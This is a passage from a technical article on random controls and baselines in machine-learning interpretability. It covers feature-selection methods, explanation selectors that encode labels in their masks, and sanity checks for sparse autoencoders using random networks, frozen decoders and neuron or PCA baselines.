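Here αⱼ is the strength the unit learns for feature j, gⱼ is random noise that varies which features the unit selects, and T is a temperature that falls from 10 to 0.01 during training. With only two features and no noise, a feature twice as strong as the other has a share of 52% at T = 10 and practically 100% at T = 0.01.

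The researchers compared their method with five selectors that need no labels. These included principal feature analysis, which uses principal components to choose individual features, and AEFS, an autoencoder that selects features by penalising its input weights. Each method chose 50 features, or 10 for the mouse data, and a linear model then reconstructed all the features from them, with lower error indicating a better selection.

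| Data | Concrete autoencoder | Best other selector | Principal components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.026 | 0.033 | 0.012 |
| Clothing images | 0.041 | 0.043 | 0.012 |
| Object images | 0.093 | 0.061 | 0.008 |
| Mouse proteins | 0.372 | 0.603 | 0.003 |
| Spoken letters | 0.299 | 0.301 | 0.009 |
| Phone sensors | 0.108 | 0.112 | 0.002 |

The concrete autoencoder won on five of the six datasets, but three of those wins were by less than 5%. The comparison includes no random subsets, so it is unclear how much any selector improved on chance. This omission matters most for images, where neighbouring pixels are often redundant.

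The same gap affects Abid and colleagues' largest experiment, on 10,463 genes. Biologists often measure about a thousand "landmark" genes, which experts chose with the help of computation, and estimate the others from them. Abid and colleagues selected 943 genes that reduced the estimation error by about 3% compared with the 943 landmark genes in their data. With a linear model, about 750 selected genes did as well as the landmarks, which could reduce measurement costs. The two sets of 943 shared only 90 genes, barely more than the 85 or so expected for two random sets of that size (943²/10,463). Since they still performed almost equally well, many other sets might too, and random sets of 943 genes would have tested this.

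### Adding features that should lose

Researchers rarely know which features matter in real data. *A Performance-Driven Benchmark for Feature Selection in Tabular Deep Learning* (Cherepanova, Levin and colleagues, 2023) dealt with this by adding extra features to 12 datasets. The extras were random noise, noisy copies of real features, or products of real features. The paper had each selection method keep as many features as the original dataset had, then trained a new network on those features.

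The table gives average ranks among ten options when half the features were extras and the new network was a multi-layer perceptron. Lower ranks are better.

| Selection method | Random noise | Noisy copies | Products |
|---|---|---|---|
| All features | 8.08 | 8.00 | 4.50 |
| Univariate filter | 2.66 | 7.33 | 6.58 |
| Lasso | 5.91 | 5.42 | 5.33 |
| Random forest | 2.91 | 4.67 | 3.25 |
| XGBoost | 2.33 | 2.67 | 3.83 |
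| LassoNet | 5.16 | 3.83 | 4.50 |
| Transformer attention | 3.83 | 3.58 | 3.50 |
| Deep Lasso | 2.33 | 2.58 | 2.67 |

(XGBoost is another collection of decision trees. The last three methods use neural networks. Deep Lasso, the researchers' own method, penalises a network during training for being sensitive to many features.)

Random noise was easy to remove, and a univariate filter did nearly as well as the best methods. The filter did badly with noisy copies, probably because a noisy copy of a strong feature can predict the label better than a weak original. With products of features, keeping all the features beat both the filter and lasso. This is reasonable because the products can contain useful information, so a selection method should not necessarily remove them.

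Deep Lasso came first or tied for first in every column, but deep selectors were not better as a group, since XGBoost beat LassoNet in all three columns. When the new network was a transformer, random forests and XGBoost were best at removing noise, with ranks of 1.75 and 1.91 against 3.66 for Deep Lasso.

Average ranks also don't show how large the differences are. With random noise, all nine selection methods were within 0.2 percentage points of each other on the Covertype dataset. On the Gesture dataset, the random forest's features gave 59.4% accuracy and Deep Lasso's gave 48.5%. The tables don't include random subsets, which would keep half of the original features on average.

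### Selectors that pass on the answer

Selection per input can fail in a way that ordinary accuracy doesn't reveal. Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Explain*, introduced L2X, which trains two networks together. A selector reads the whole input and picks k features. A predictor sees only those features, with zeros in place of the rest, and tries to reproduce the output of the model under study. For a classifier, training maximises the average of:

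Σ P(y | x) log g(y | selected features of x)

The sum is over the classes y, where P is the model's probability and g is the predictor's. After training, L2X explains a new input in a single pass, while LIME has to evaluate the model thousands of times. INVASE, a related method, decides separately whether to keep each feature and penalises the number it keeps, so the mask can vary in size.

*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan et al., 2021) showed that when the selector and predictor are trained jointly, the selector can pass the answer to the predictor through its choice of features. For example, suppose every image has four pixels. The first two are always white, so they contain no information. The other two have independent brightness values, evenly spread between 0 and 1. The class is A if pixel 3 is brighter than pixel 4, and B otherwise.

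Suppose the selector may keep only one pixel. It can infer the class from the whole image, then keep pixel 1 for class A and pixel 2 for class B. The predictor quickly learns this code and is right every time, even though neither pixel's value is related to the class. An honest explanation that always keeps pixel 3 allows at most 75% accuracy, which the predictor reaches by guessing A when pixel 3 is brighter than 0.5 and B otherwise.

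A mask can reveal the class through which features it keeps. An MNIST image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels, so the position of a single kept pixel could distinguish 784 classes, far more than the ten needed. Jethani and colleagues proved that if the input determines the class and there are at least as many features as classes, the best solution for a jointly trained selector with a penalty on mask size keeps at most one feature.

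Jointly trained selectors can also omit a feature that determines which other features matter. For example, a blood test for heart injury may determine whether a doctor should look at a heart scan or a chest X-ray. The selector can omit the blood test and keep the scan for some patients and the X-ray for others, and the predictor can infer the test result from which image was kept. In three artificial datasets with such a feature, L2X selected it for 24% to 62% of examples and INVASE for 38% to 47%, although it mattered for all of them.

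### An independent evaluator

Retraining a predictor on the masked inputs doesn't solve the problem, because the new predictor can learn the same code. Jethani and colleagues instead propose EVAL-X, an evaluator trained on random masks that keep each feature with probability one half. These masks are independent of the class, so the evaluator has no code to learn. *Don't be fooled* (2023) points out that a single evaluator can score any explanation method, whereas ROAR needs new models for each.

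In the four-pixel example, an ideal evaluator of this kind gives the following accuracies:

| Selection | Jointly trained predictor | Independent evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel 1 for A, pixel 2 for B | 100% | 50% |
| Always pixel 3 | 75% | 75% |
| One random pixel | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| All four pixels | 100% | 100% |

Jethani and colleagues found the same pattern on MNIST, where a network given every pixel reached 97.8%. They also tested REAL-X, a selector whose predictor is trained only on random masks, and BASE-X, which uses the same optimiser and penalty as REAL-X but trains the selector and predictor jointly.

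| Selector | Its own predictor | EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X, one pixel | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

Ranking the selectors by their own predictors' accuracy would have put L2X first, even though its explanations were almost useless to the independent evaluator. BASE-X is a particularly informative baseline because, without it, a better optimiser would have remained a possible explanation for REAL-X's lead over L2X and INVASE.

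The EVAL-X scores still need a random control. The random masks used to train EVAL-X on MNIST keep about 392 pixels and almost never fewer than 340, so an image with only one visible pixel is unlike anything it was trained on. This mismatch may explain part of L2X's fall to 11.4%. Scoring random single pixels and the best fixed pixel with the same evaluator would show how much. REAL-X also has an advantage on this test because its training rewards nearly what EVAL-X measures.

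### What the evaluator misses

A selector can also inflate its EVAL-X score by choosing evidence that happens to point to the right answer. Suppose the class in the four-pixel example is A. The evaluator gives A a probability equal to the brightness of pixel 3 if it receives that pixel, and 1 minus the brightness of pixel 4 if it receives that one. Pixel 3 is brighter than pixel 4, so the two probabilities add up to more than 1 and at least one of them is above 50%. The same argument works for B. A selector with access to the class can therefore always keep one pixel that leads the evaluator to the right answer. It scores 100%, while no fixed pixel scores more than 75%. REAL-X trains its selector against a predictor of this kind, so its selector could learn to do the same.

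*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* tested, on film reviews, a method that took only the model's predicted label and picked the words in the review most typical of that label in the training data. EVAL-X reached 83.7% accuracy with 10 of these words and 92.4% with 100, compared with the original model's 92.5% on full reviews. The words contain information about the label, so EVAL-X should predict well from them. But the method used nothing from the model except its predicted label, so the words cannot show how the model reached it. This makes the method a useful baseline, because a selector that scores no better has not shown that it found anything beyond the predicted label.

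Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, define encoding in terms of conditional dependence. Roughly, an explanation encodes the answer if knowing which features were selected helps to predict the label even when their values are already known. For example, a brightness of 0.6 in pixel 3 suggests A with 60% probability, but anyone who knows that the selector picks favourable evidence can be certain of A. Puli and colleagues prove that neither EVAL-X nor ROAR reliably ranks non-encoding explanations above encoding ones. They propose STRIPE-X, a score that does, and used it to find encoding in explanations that large language models generated for film-review sentiment.

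### Random words and random spans

For text, random selections should be the same length as the method's selections. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* also includes this control for film reviews, where every method keeps 10% of the words. The table gives comprehensiveness (higher is better) and sufficiency (lower is better).

| Words chosen by | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
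|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.01 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| Attention weights | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| Random choice | 0.01 | 0.06 |

All three methods easily beat random words on comprehensiveness, but integrated gradients and attention weights did worse than random words on sufficiency. A researcher who reported only sufficiency would have found two of the three methods worse than chance.

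A method that selects a whole passage should be compared with random passages of the same length, not with scattered random words. Suppose a 200-word review has ten words of opinion next to each other near the middle, and the method selects a span of 20 words. Twenty scattered random words include at least one opinion word 66% of the time, but a random 20-word span does so only 16% of the time (29 of the 181 possible starting points). Both contain about one opinion word on average, but the span usually has none and occasionally has all ten. If one opinion word is enough for the classifier to label the review, scattered words are a much stronger baseline than random spans.

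## Random controls for sparse autoencoders

An SAE's score depends on several components that a researcher can randomise separately: the network that turns text into activations, the SAE's encoder, and its decoder. The encoder (W and b in z = σ(Wh + b)) determines when each latent is active, and the columns of the decoder (D) are the latents' directions. Some tests also push activations along a latent's direction, which the researcher can replace with a random one.

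| What to randomise | What stays the same | What a tie with the real SAE suggests |
|---|---|---|
| The network's weights | Text, architecture, SAE training | The score comes from the text or the architecture, not from what the network learned |
| The SAE's encoder | Network, decoder training | The score doesn't require learned activation patterns |
| The SAE's decoder | Network, encoder training | The score doesn't require learned directions |
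| Which direction belongs to which latent | The directions and activations themselves | The score ignores whether the two match |
| The direction of a change to the activations | The size of the change | The effect comes from the size of the change |

Guided backpropagation failed a test that scrambles the network's weights. Applying the same test to SAEs requires training a new SAE on the scrambled network. A random SAE needs the same L0 as the trained SAE, or the comparison mixes the effects of randomness and sparsity. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) includes a control with random weights and an activation threshold tuned to match the trained SAE's L0.

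### SAEs trained on random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on randomised versions of the same models. In one version, they replaced every weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance. In another, they kept the trained embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent tokens at the input) and randomised the layers. A third was the model before training. They also built a version that should fail, in which the trained model received a fresh random embedding for every occurrence of a token, so two occurrences of "Paris" had unrelated embeddings.

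They scored the latents by automated interpretability, which, as in SAEBench, tests how well a language model's description of a latent predicts where the latent activates. In their version, a language model gets the description and passages with some tokens marked, and judges whether the marked tokens activated the latent. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1.

On the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised networks overlapped, while the version with fresh embeddings stayed near chance. Reconstruction scores followed a broadly similar pattern. On the smallest models, the randomised networks scored lower than the trained ones, and the gap narrowed as the models grew. Heap and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which SAEs did worse on random networks, one with a one-layer transformer and one with models trained on chess. Similar scores for trained and randomised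 networks are therefore common in large language models but not universal.

One reason for it may be that text is already sparse. Suppose the input to a network is x = As + noise, where s lists which of many concepts are present (nearly all zeros) and the columns of A are their directions. Multiplying by a random matrix R gives:

Rx = (RA)s + R × noise

The concepts in s are the same, and only their directions have changed. An SAE can still find them, and a language model can still describe them, because each latent responds to particular words. In toy experiments, Heap and colleagues found that random networks could also make their inputs look sparser, and they leave open which effect matters more. Either way, the SAE could be a faithful explanation of a network that does little except pass its input along.

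The paper's first version was titled *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*. The later version makes the narrower claim that a high average interpretability score doesn't show that SAEs capture what a trained network has learned, though it accepts that they may well do so.

Heap and colleagues expected the latents themselves to differ, with simple word detectors in random networks and more abstract latents in trained ones. To measure this, they took the passages that most activate a latent and calculated the share q of its total activation that falls on each token t:

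Token entropy = −Σ qₜ ln qₜ

A latent that is active only on "court" has an entropy of 0. One that is equally active on "court", "judge", "trial" and "verdict" has an entropy of ln 4, or 1.39. In the trained models, entropy rose from the early to the late layers. In the randomised networks, it was generally lower and did not rise, which means the latents mostly responded to one or a few tokens.

This measure showed a difference that the interpretability score did not, but the two should be read together. The version with fresh embeddings had high entropy in every layer, because its latents had no consistent tokens to respond to. The measure can also miss abstraction. A latent that activates on "bank" only when the text is about money has an entropy of 0, even though the network must use the context to tell the two senses apart.

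### Synthetic activations with known features

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so researchers also test SAEs on artificial activations built from known features. The perfect SAE in *Sparse but Wrong* came from a test of this kind with 50 features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, because SAEs for language models usually have many times more latents than the activations have dimensions. Each artificial activation is a sum of about 20 features with random strengths. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, matching the total number of features and the approximate number in each activation.

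A feature counted as recovered if some latent's direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with it (1 means the same direction, and 0 means a right angle). The researchers ran the test with features that were equally frequent and with features whose frequencies varied widely, as they seem to in real text.

| SAE design | Recovered, equal frequencies | Recovered, varied frequencies |
|---|---|---|
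| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 0.1% | 9% |
| JumpReLU | 0.1% | 7% |
| Matryoshka | 0.03% | 7–9% |

(JumpReLU learns a separate activation threshold for each latent.)

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs explained 71% of the variance but recovered fewer than a tenth of the features when feature frequencies varied. The preprint's abstract presented this as a result about SAEs in general, but the ICML version's abstract limits it to three of the four designs.

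The SAEs also did better than the 9% suggests, because Korznikov and colleagues found that they recovered almost exclusively the frequent features. The most common features appeared in about one activation in 16 and the rarest in about one in 316,000, with the frequencies spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. The most frequent 9% of features therefore account for about 59% of all the times that any feature is active, and the most frequent 43% account for almost 99%. This means the share of active features that the SAEs missed in a typical activation was much smaller than the share they missed overall.

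That explanation does not apply to the result for equal frequencies. BatchTopK and JumpReLU explained 67% of the variance and each recovered three features out of 3,200. TopK recovered practically all of them from the same kind of data, so the data contained enough information to recover them. TopK and BatchTopK are very similar. TopK keeps the largest activations for each input, while BatchTopK keeps the largest across a batch of inputs. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's simpler rule may be more stable in this setting. Such a large gap between similar designs suggests a problem with how some designs train rather than a limit on SAEs in general.

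The synthetic test lacks a random control for reconstruction, but it is possible to estimate one. Take 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, activate the K = 20 that lie closest to the activation, and scale them as well as possible. If their average cosine similarity with the activation is c, the variance explained is roughly:

Kc² / (1 + (K − 1)c²)

In 100 dimensions, the 20 of 3,200 random directions closest to a given activation have an average cosine similarity to it of about 0.28, which is enough to explain 63% of the variance. The trained SAEs explain barely more, at 67%. With this many directions to choose from, an SAE can reconstruct activations fairly well without finding a single true feature, so explained variance is weak evidence of feature recovery here.

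Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) made the artificial activations more realistic in *SynthSAEBench*. Their standard model has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Most features belong to hierarchies, in which a feature like "golden retriever" can be active only when "dog" is. Many also tend to occur together. They score the latents' directions and activations separately, which matters because a latent can point in the right direction but be active at the wrong times. They describe the benchmark as a lower bound, since a design that fails when every feature really is a direction is unlikely to work in a language model.

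They also tested Matching Pursuit SAEs, which pick latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before picking the next. These SAEs improved reconstruction by using chance overlaps between directions, but did not learn the true features.

The two groups disagree about Matryoshka. It recovered features best among the five designs that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compared. When Korznikov and colleagues ran their own four designs on the same benchmark, it came last:

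| SAE design | Average best cosine, L0 = 20 | Average best cosine, L0 = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| JumpReLU | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| BatchTopK | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| Matryoshka | 0.31 | 0.38 |

Several differences could explain this. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not include TopK, required each latent to match a different feature, and varied L0 from 15 to 45, around the true value of 34. Korznikov and colleagues used one L0 well below the true value and one about three times as high, and kept the training settings from their own synthetic test. Until someone runs both sets of settings side by side, we can't safely generalise either ranking. Random directions would score about 0.13 to 0.15 in this space, so even the lowest score in the table reflects some learning.

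### Freezing half of the SAE

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues made random controls by restricting what an SAE can learn. They trained ordinary SAEs with 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model, alongside three restricted versions. In the frozen decoder, every latent keeps its random starting direction and only the encoder is trained. In the frozen encoder, the weights that determine what each latent responds to stay random, while the activation thresholds and the decoder are trained. In the soft-frozen decoder, directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value. All versions used the same training data and settings.

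They compared the versions on explained variance, automated interpretability, probing and editing. The probing test trains a probe on the one or five latents whose average activation differs most between texts with and without a concept. The editing test, from SAEBench, tries to make the model place Paris in Japan. The researchers train a mask to select latents, then copy those latents' values from Tokyo to Paris. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same. An edit that does nothing gets 0 for the first and 1 for the second, for an average of 0.5.

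| BatchTopK, L0 = 160 | Variance explained | Probe, one latent | Probe, five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| No information | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The abstract reports that the controls match trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and editing (0.73 against 0.72). No single control achieved all three scores. The soft-frozen decoder produced the interpretability and editing scores, and the frozen decoder produced the probing score. The soft-frozen decoder was well behind on probing, especially with five latents.

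The fully frozen versions lose much more. On editing, the trained SAE scores 0.22 above an edit that does nothing, and the frozen decoder scores 0.05 above it. On reconstruction, the frozen JumpReLU versions explain 58% and about 60% of the variance, compared with 85% for the trained one.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested a later layer of Gemma and a layer of Llama-3-8B. On editing at these layers, trained SAEs scored 0.51 to 0.53 and the controls scored 0.48 to 0.52. All of these are close to the score for doing nothing, so their similarity doesn't show that the controls edit as well as trained SAEs. On probing with one latent, the gap at the later Gemma layer was wider than at layer 12, with the trained BatchTopK SAE scoring 0.81 and the best control 0.76.

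The right control also depends on which half of the SAE a test uses. Interpretability and probing depend only on when latents are active, which the encoder determines. Freezing the decoder therefore restricts these tests only mildly, because the encoder can still learn. Freezing the encoder restricts them more directly, and it lowered scores more. In probing with one latent, the SAE with a frozen encoder kept 62% of the trained SAE's margin over guessing, compared with 87% for the one with a frozen decoder. On interpretability, only about 30% of the frozen encoder's latents scored above 0.7, whereas the trained SAE averaged 0.90. Some latents with random encoder weights are easy to describe (one responded to the names of sports teams), but most are not.

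### How random is the soft-frozen decoder?

The strongest matches come from the soft-frozen decoder, so how to interpret them depends on how much that version can learn. Korznikov and colleagues argue that it can learn very little. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, the probability that a given feature has a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with any of the 73,728 starting directions is below 10⁻³¹⁵. They conclude that the latents cannot align with real features beyond chance.

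The calculation shows only that no latent can point exactly at the feature. It can still point much of the way there. Suppose a latent starts in direction w, at a right angle to a feature t, where both have length 1. The direction

v = 0.8w + 0.6t

also has length 1, since 0.64 + 0.36 = 1. Its cosine similarity is 0.8 with the start, which the rule allows, and 0.6 with the feature. The typical cosine similarity between a random direction and the feature is only about 0.02. If the SAE uses the latent that happens to start closest to the feature, at about 0.09, it can reach 0.67.

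Several latents can do better together. If ten of them move towards the same feature and are equally active, their learned parts add up while their random parts largely cancel:

Cosine of the sum = (10 × 0.6) / √((10 × 0.6)² + 10 × 0.8²) = 0.92

An SAE with an L0 of 160 can afford to spend ten latents on an important feature. The encoder is also free to learn throughout. The soft-frozen decoder is therefore a restricted SAE, not a random one, and a stricter limit would make it a much better random control:

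| Lowest cosine allowed with the start | Highest cosine with a feature at a right angle to the start |
|---|---|
| 1 (fully frozen) | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.14 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 |
| 0.8 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 |

Korznikov and colleagues chose 0.8 after watching an ordinary JumpReLU SAE train. After 5% of training it explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, and most of its directions had hardly moved. After 10%, the similarities with the starting directions were concentrated near 0.8. They call this lazy training, meaning that the SAE improves mostly through small adjustments to random directions. If that is right, the soft-frozen version can make most of the changes an ordinary SAE makes early in training, when nearly all its gains occur, so we should expect the two to score similarly.

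In the synthetic test, a latent with a cosine similarity of 0.6 or 0.67 to a feature does not count as having recovered it. Yet an SAE made of such latents matched the trained SAE on editing and came close on interpretability. An SAE can evidently score well on these two tests even when its latents point a long way from any feature, so a high score doesn't show that it has found the network's true features.

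### Interpreting a near-match

When a random control nearly matches an SAE on probing, part of the match can come from the size of the dictionary, because the researcher picks the best latent out of tens of thousands. Suppose that texts with and without a concept differ by 10 standard deviations along the best direction in a space of 2,304 dimensions, with equal noise in every direction. A probe on the whole activation would be almost perfect, while a probe on a typical random direction would be about 53% accurate. Picking the best of 1,000 random directions raises this to about 63%, and picking the best of 73,728 raises it to about 67%. Real activations are noisier in some directions than in others, but picking the best direction has the same kind of effect, so a random control needs as many latents as the SAE.

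Korznikov and colleagues offer this explanation for their probing results and suggest that it also accounts for the interpretability scores. It fits those scores less well, because the researchers drew 200 active latents at random for that test instead of choosing the best, so a larger dictionary gave the controls no more chances to score well.

An imprecise test can also produce a tie. Chanin scored one public SAE five times, on the same layer of the same Gemma model, changing only the random seed. On SAEBench's one-latent probing test, two single scores had to differ by at least 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. The gap between the trained SAE and the frozen decoder was 0.03, which is too small to show which is better. With five latents, the threshold was 0.012 and the gap was 0.05. These thresholds are only a guide because they come from a different SAE, but the five-latent test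 probably separated the trained SAE from every control.

If the tie between trained and frozen SAEs is real, it is stronger evidence against the test than against the trained SAE. Two SAEs can get the same score even if only one has found real features, as long as the score doesn't depend on finding them. Korznikov and colleagues overlook this when they discuss TopK. It recovered nearly every feature in the easier synthetic setting, but on real activations its frozen versions stayed competitive with the trained one, and they take this as a sign that the synthetic success was an artefact. However, if the tests can't distinguish learned latents from restricted ones, the tie is no evidence that TopK failed on real activations.

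The published conclusion changed in the same direction. The preprint's abstract said that current SAEs do not reliably decompose a model's internal mechanisms. The ICML version concludes that current metrics are insufficient to certify that SAEs have learned meaningful features, which is closer to what the experiments support.

Sometimes the control scores higher than the trained SAE, which clearly indicates a fault in the test. Chanin saved copies of four SAEs during training and ran SAEBench on each copy. Two of its measures test whether removing selected latents affects only the intended concept. When the 500 most relevant latents were removed, both scores fell as training went on, so barely trained SAEs scored higher than finished ones. Early copies are convenient controls because they require no extra training run.

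For new SAE designs, Korznikov and colleagues recommend a minimal protocol:

1. Train all three frozen versions alongside the new SAE, with the same data and settings.
2. Score them on every metric that the paper uses to argue that the SAE has learned meaningful features.
3. Use several random seeds where possible.
4. Read the gap on each metric separately, instead of declaring an overall pass or fail.

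Each of their SAEs took about 12 hours to train on one A100 GPU, so the three controls would add about 36 GPU-hours per seed for each SAE design. Most groups that train SAEs could manage this. The protocol would be more informative if researchers also ran the soft-frozen decoder at a stricter limit, such as 0.95, and named the control used in each comparison. Taking the best control for each metric is a fair way to test the metrics, but it gives the impression that a single random SAE matches a trained one on all of them.

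### Random directions that match the data

Another kind of test changes a network's activations along some direction and measures the effect on the output. The obvious control is a change of the same length in a random direction, with every direction equally likely (isotropic). But real activations vary a lot along some directions and hardly at all along others, and a network is likely to be more sensitive to changes along the directions in which its activations normally vary.

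Suppose that activations have 1,000 dimensions, with variance 9 along 100 of them and 1 along the other 900, and that later layers use only the 100 high-variance dimensions. An isotropic random change has 10% of its squared length in those 100 dimensions. A random change with the same covariance as the activations has 900/(900 + 900), or about half, of its squared length there. If an SAE's reconstruction error has 40% there, it looks four times as harmful as the isotropic control but slightly less harmful than the covariance-matched control.

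In 2024, Wes Gurnee found that replacing a GPT-2 small activation with its SAE reconstruction changed the model's predictions much more than moving the activation the same distance in an isotropic random direction. Researchers called the SAE's errors pathological because they seemed to affect exactly what the model was sensitive to.

Daniel (2024) reran the comparison on about 2 million tokens with better controls. Stefan Heimersheim had earlier generated random activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones, then moved the original activation towards them. But the direction from the original activation x to a random activation r is r − x, so moving along it partly erases x, and this alone makes the effect larger. Daniel instead used the difference between two matched random activations, r₁ − r₂. This direction doesn't depend on x, has zero mean, and keeps the shape of the covariance.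 As a second control, Daniel used the difference between two real activations from other tokens.

Both controls changed the model's predictions far more than isotropic directions did. The SAE errors no longer looked abnormal compared with these controls, so they had seemed abnormal mostly because the isotropic control was too weak. In layer 6, the errors had nearly the same average effect as the matched random directions for SAEs with a range of L0 values. In other layers, the errors were sometimes more harmful than the control and sometimes less, and Daniel could not say why.

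Daniel then tested the directions of individual latents. All the groups of SAE latents had more effect than isotropic directions. Earlier work had taken this as evidence that SAEs find the directions a model uses. The result against the matched control depended on the type of SAE and its L0. Latents from sparser SAEs had larger effects, but Daniel notes that this may be because their directions lie closer to those in which activations vary most. These results are averages over many tokens, and individual cases were less clear.

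A matched control is stricter than an isotropic one because SAE latents can't outperform it merely by finding high-variance directions. The isotropic control is enough to support the claim that the latents have more effect than arbitrary directions, but the claim that they capture more than the overall spread of the activations needs the matched control.

Matching the covariance does not always produce a stronger control. Korznikov and colleagues tried both covariance-matched and isotropic starting directions in their frozen SAEs. For BatchTopK, matched directions raised the variance explained from 43% to 57% when the decoder was frozen, but lowered it from 48% to 11% when the encoder was frozen. Random encoder weights that all favour the same few high-variance directions probably make many latents respond to the same thing, which gives the decoder less information for reconstructing the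 input. Their protocol therefore uses matched directions for the frozen decoder and isotropic ones for the other two versions.

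## Neurons and principal components as baselines for sparse autoencoders

A random control tests whether an SAE has learned anything, but not whether it was worth training, because researchers can already study a network's neurons directly. Principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis (ICA) take little extra computation, since both find a set of directions from a sample of activations. If an SAE explains no more than these baselines at the same sparsity, it adds another model and its reconstruction errors without any benefit.

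### What PCA and ICA can represent

PCA finds the directions along which activations vary most, all at right angles. ICA looks for directions whose values are statistically independent, and these can meet at any angle. An SAE can return more directions than the activations have dimensions, but PCA and ICA in their standard forms cannot.

Suppose activations have two dimensions and two unrelated concepts, A and B, are equally common and equally strong. A has the direction (1, 0) and B has (0.6, 0.8). The first principal component lies halfway between them, with a cosine similarity of 0.89 to each. It captures 80% of the variance but does not distinguish A from B. ICA can recover both directions because the concepts occur independently. If a third concept shares the same two dimensions, ICA still returns only two directions, while an SAE can have three latents.

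PCA is therefore a strong baseline for reconstruction and a weak one for interpretability. Nearly every principal component has a non-zero value on every token, so comparing PCA with an SAE at equal sparsity requires choosing which components to keep. Keeping the same first k components for every token puts PCA at a disadvantage, because an SAE can choose different latents for each token. A fairer comparison keeps the k largest values on each token. If a token's values on four components are 1, 5, 2 and 4, the first two account for 57% of the squared length (26/46) and the largest two for 89% (41/46).

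### The comparisons that favoured SAEs

The early SAE papers included these baselines, and SAEs did better. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Anthropic researchers trained SAEs on a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. A human rater scored neurons and latents from 0 to 14 for how well a single hypothesis explained their activations, using examples from the whole range of activation strengths. The median neuron scored 0 and the median latent scored 12. Cammarata explains in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that a score of 0 meant the rater could not form any hypothesis.

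*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) used automated interpretability instead of a human rater to compare SAE latents with PCA, ICA, random directions and the individual coordinates of the residual stream. The latents scored highest, most clearly in the early layers.

Another argument for SAEs was that their latents did not seem to correspond to neurons. *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* found that 4% of latent directions were well explained by one neuron, 4% by two to ten neurons, and 92% only by many neurons at once.

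Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to circuits in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. On subject-verb agreement in a small Pythia model, about 100 SAE latents accounted for most of the model's performance, while about 1,500 neurons accounted for only half of it. They concluded that latents were the better units for circuits. They also warned that the SAE error nodes in their circuits were not comparable with neurons.

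### Where to measure a neuron

Arora and colleagues found that earlier circuit studies had measured neurons in the wrong place when comparing them with sparse autoencoders. The studies treated each output of the MLP block's down projection as a neuron. This projection is a matrix that shrinks the vector of neuron activations to the length of the residual stream, so each output is a weighted sum of all the activations in the layer.

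Suppose only one neuron is active, with an activation of 2, and its column in the down projection is (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0.5). The MLP output is then (1, −1, 1, 1). A circuit needs one unit to describe this before the down projection and four after it. In Llama 3.1 8B, the model that Arora and colleagues studied, one neuron can affect all 4,096 output coordinates.

They reran the agreement test from Marks and colleagues. A typical input is "The secretaries near the cars", which the model should continue with "have" rather than "has". Its counterfactual replaces "secretaries" with "secretary". For each of four sentence templates, they used 300 such pairs to rank the units and 40 new pairs to evaluate the circuits. They kept the highest-ranked units, mean-ablated the rest, and computed faithfulness and completeness. The same neuron at two token positions counted as two units.

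Circuits of MLP activations, measured before the down projection, were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs, even though each layer has 3.5 times as many neurons as output coordinates.

Arora and colleagues suggest that the neurons do better because they form a privileged basis, meaning that the architecture makes concepts more likely to line up with individual coordinates. This isn't true of the MLP output, because if a researcher rotates it so that each new coordinate mixes the old ones, rotating the weights applied to it can largely undo the change.

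Rotating neuron values before applying the nonlinear function, then rotating them back, can change the result because the function acts on each neuron separately. For example, a function that sets negative values to zero turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating (1, −1) by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, 0), which the function leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). Since the result depends on the choice of coordinates, training can favor some coordinates over others.

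The right baseline therefore depends on where the SAE reads its activations:

| Activations | Privileged basis? | Suitable baselines |
|---|---|---|
| MLP, before the down projection | Yes | Neurons, PCA, ICA |
| MLP output | No | The neurons that produce it, PCA, ICA |
| Attention output or residual stream | No | PCA, ICA; for circuits, also the MLP neurons |

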